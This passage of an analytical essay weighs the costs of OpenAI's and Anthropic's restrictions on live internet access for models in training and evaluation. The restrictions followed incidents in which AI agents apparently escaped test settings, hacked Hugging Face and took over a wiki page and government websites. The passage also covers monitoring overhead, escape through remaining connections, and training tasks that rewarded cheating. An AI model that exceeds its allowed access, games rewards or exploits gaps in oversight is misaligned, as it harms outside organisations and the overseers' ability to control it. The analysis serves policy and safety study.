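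Checking for past incidents also took a lot of work. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The larger search found nothing else as serious. A laboratory that keeps its tests reliably offline has far fewer transcripts to check, which offsets some of the drawbacks of the restriction.

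### Which costs have numbers

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. The table separates the kinds of cost and lists the figures the two companies have given. Most of these figures cover the wider security effort, not only the loss of live internet access.

| Kind of cost | OpenAI | Anthropic |
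|---|---|---|
| Delay | Two weeks in summer, about 11 days from 20 September | "Several weeks" for higher-risk training |
| Computing | Monitoring takes about 20% of the inference it covers | No figure in August |
| Staff | No figure in August | About 150 product engineers, plus some researchers |
| Infrastructure | Described, without a price | Described, without a price |
| Less realistic tests and training | No figure in August | No figure in August |
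| Lost ability | No figure in August | No figure in August |

OpenAI's two pauses stopped some of its most important training for a total of about 25 of the 99 days from mid-July to 23 October. The real delay could be shorter, because researchers can plan and analyse while training is paused. It could also be longer, because the largest planned run was still on hold after the first pause ended and other work had to wait for new systems.

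These delays can also be an argument for a restriction. For example, if training on stored pages had slowed OpenAI's research all year but prevented every incident that would otherwise have stopped it, the company would have done more research over those 99 days as long as the slowdown was less than 25%. This comparison overstates the restriction's benefit, because concern about Astra contributed to the first pause and stored pages can't prevent every escape. Still, a developer that expects to stop work after each incident has a selfish reason to accept some loss of speed.

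**Computing.** Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights, and monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers. The effect on the total is

extra inference = 20% × share of inference monitored

If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, its total inference would rise by 10%. It hasn't said what share it monitors. False alarms can also interrupt work. When the monitors report a likely breach of an important boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false positive, and should pause the work if they can't.

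Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting strict criteria, and most had returned by early summer. If each engineer cost the company $500,000 a year and was away for three months, the engineers' time alone would have cost about $19 million, and the features they didn't build may have been worth more.

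But Anthropic began this effort in April, before the July incidents. It wanted to protect its models from theft and control the growing number of agents its staff used, and it blocked outgoing connections from its computing clusters by default as part of the same work. The figure of 150 engineers therefore reflects how much work it takes to secure a whole laboratory, and only a small part of their time can have gone to restricting internet access.

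The same caution applies to a freeze in April, when Anthropic stopped all changes to its practice environments for roughly a month. It was mainly trying to fix tasks that rewarded cheating, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty in some way. The freeze gave staff time to repair tasks that would otherwise have kept producing bad training, which probably made up for part of the lost month.

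To measure any ability lost by training on stored pages, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, one using live pages and the other stored pages. It would then have to compare them on real work. Training a smaller pair would cost less and might give a rough idea, but it could miss a loss that appears only in models good enough to carry out long tasks on real sites.

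The quality of later models doesn't show whether cutting live access harmed them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after announcing that it would slow the model's development, but nobody can compare it with a version developed without the slowdown. Models released soon after 23 October are no more useful as evidence, since much of their training probably took place before the restriction. Even a later model that scored well might have scored better with live access, and a low score might have an unrelated cause.

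### Adler's objection

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would be a heavy burden. Researchers normally control their experiments remotely, and Adler argued that without an outside connection they would in effect have to work inside the data centre, wherever it was. He wasn't sure the gain in safety would justify that burden for a company that did this alone.

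Adler isn't an obvious defender of the industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* links Adler to Guidelight AI Standards and credits that group with a leading part in an open letter. The blog's author hoped the letter would bring AI companies and campaigners for a pause closer together. Adler's doubt is about one company acting alone, and it would be weaker if every developer had to accept the same burden.

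A week after Fortune published these remarks, OpenAI announced its restriction. Сизов found this notable because people at the leading laboratories had insisted that such a separation was practically impossible. In September, for example, an OpenAI security engineer complained online that almost every post drew comments asking why the company couldn't just disconnect its models. The engineer thought the commenters misunderstood what the laboratories were dealing with.

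However, OpenAI has not done what Adler described. It cut live access for models in training, but the data centres they run in still have outside connections. The company concedes that complete isolation isn't yet feasible, because some of its monitoring and testing depends on those connections. Its researchers can presumably still work from their offices, so it avoids the largest drawback Adler had in mind.

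Keeping some connections also gives less protection than full disconnection, because a model that finds a flaw could escape through any of them. OpenAI therefore has to keep monitoring and testing the barriers. Full disconnection would reduce that continuing spending, but OpenAI would have to pay to move people and tools into the data centre. Which option is cheaper depends on how quickly models get better at finding flaws. For example, if monitoring had to grow from 20% of inference to 100%, moving the researchers might look reasonable.

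### Pressure to keep or drop the restrictions

Most of the direct harm in these incidents fell on other organisations, which by itself gives a developer too little reason to prevent it. But the publicity also hurt the laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives demanded an explanation from OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack. The company promised a technical report and a review with outside advisers. In September, evidence emerged that its agents had also taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. A company already criticised in this way would find another incident much harder to explain, particularly if it had just restored live access.

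Governments added to the pressure but had not yet forced anyone to act. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported in August that American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency. These companies may hope that restricting themselves will make lawmakers less likely to impose stricter limits, and that motive would weaken if Congress lost interest.

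Competition gives OpenAI a reason to keep training on the live web. A rival that does so avoids the expense of building a stored version, and its model may cope better with real sites. Anthropic's restriction doesn't remove this worry for OpenAI, because it covers evaluations and not training. A less realistic evaluation can mislead a developer about what its model can do, but it doesn't weaken the model. OpenAI's restriction could weaken its model, so OpenAI is taking the greater competitive risk.

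The obvious remedy is a common rule for developers, and Anthropic called in August for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Each of those conditions is difficult to meet. Competition law in the United States and elsewhere limits what rivals may agree to, and an agreement to develop products more slowly could look like an agreement to offer customers less, so companies have a reason to announce restrictions separately or ask a government to set the rule. Verification is hard because outsiders can't easily see whether a model in training is using live pages or stored ones.

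So far, the events fit the competition argument only in part. Both companies resumed work as soon as they thought they safely could, and OpenAI released Astra within about a month of slowing it down, as one would expect if delay hurts them. But they resumed under stricter rules each time. OpenAI isolated its riskier work in August and took all its frontier training off the live internet in October, although no law required it to and its main rivals had not publicly committed to do the same.

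OpenAI may have been willing to adopt the restriction because of its form. Models still get much of the value of web practice from stored pages, and the restriction doesn't disrupt researchers' work because the data centre stays connected. Customers also notice a restriction on training much less than one on the product they use, so few would leave because of it. The October decisions are therefore better evidence that developers will accept a restriction with a good substitute than that they will accept one however much they lose by it. They would be stronger evidence of the latter if OpenAI kept its models offline after a rival had gained a clear lead by training on the live web.
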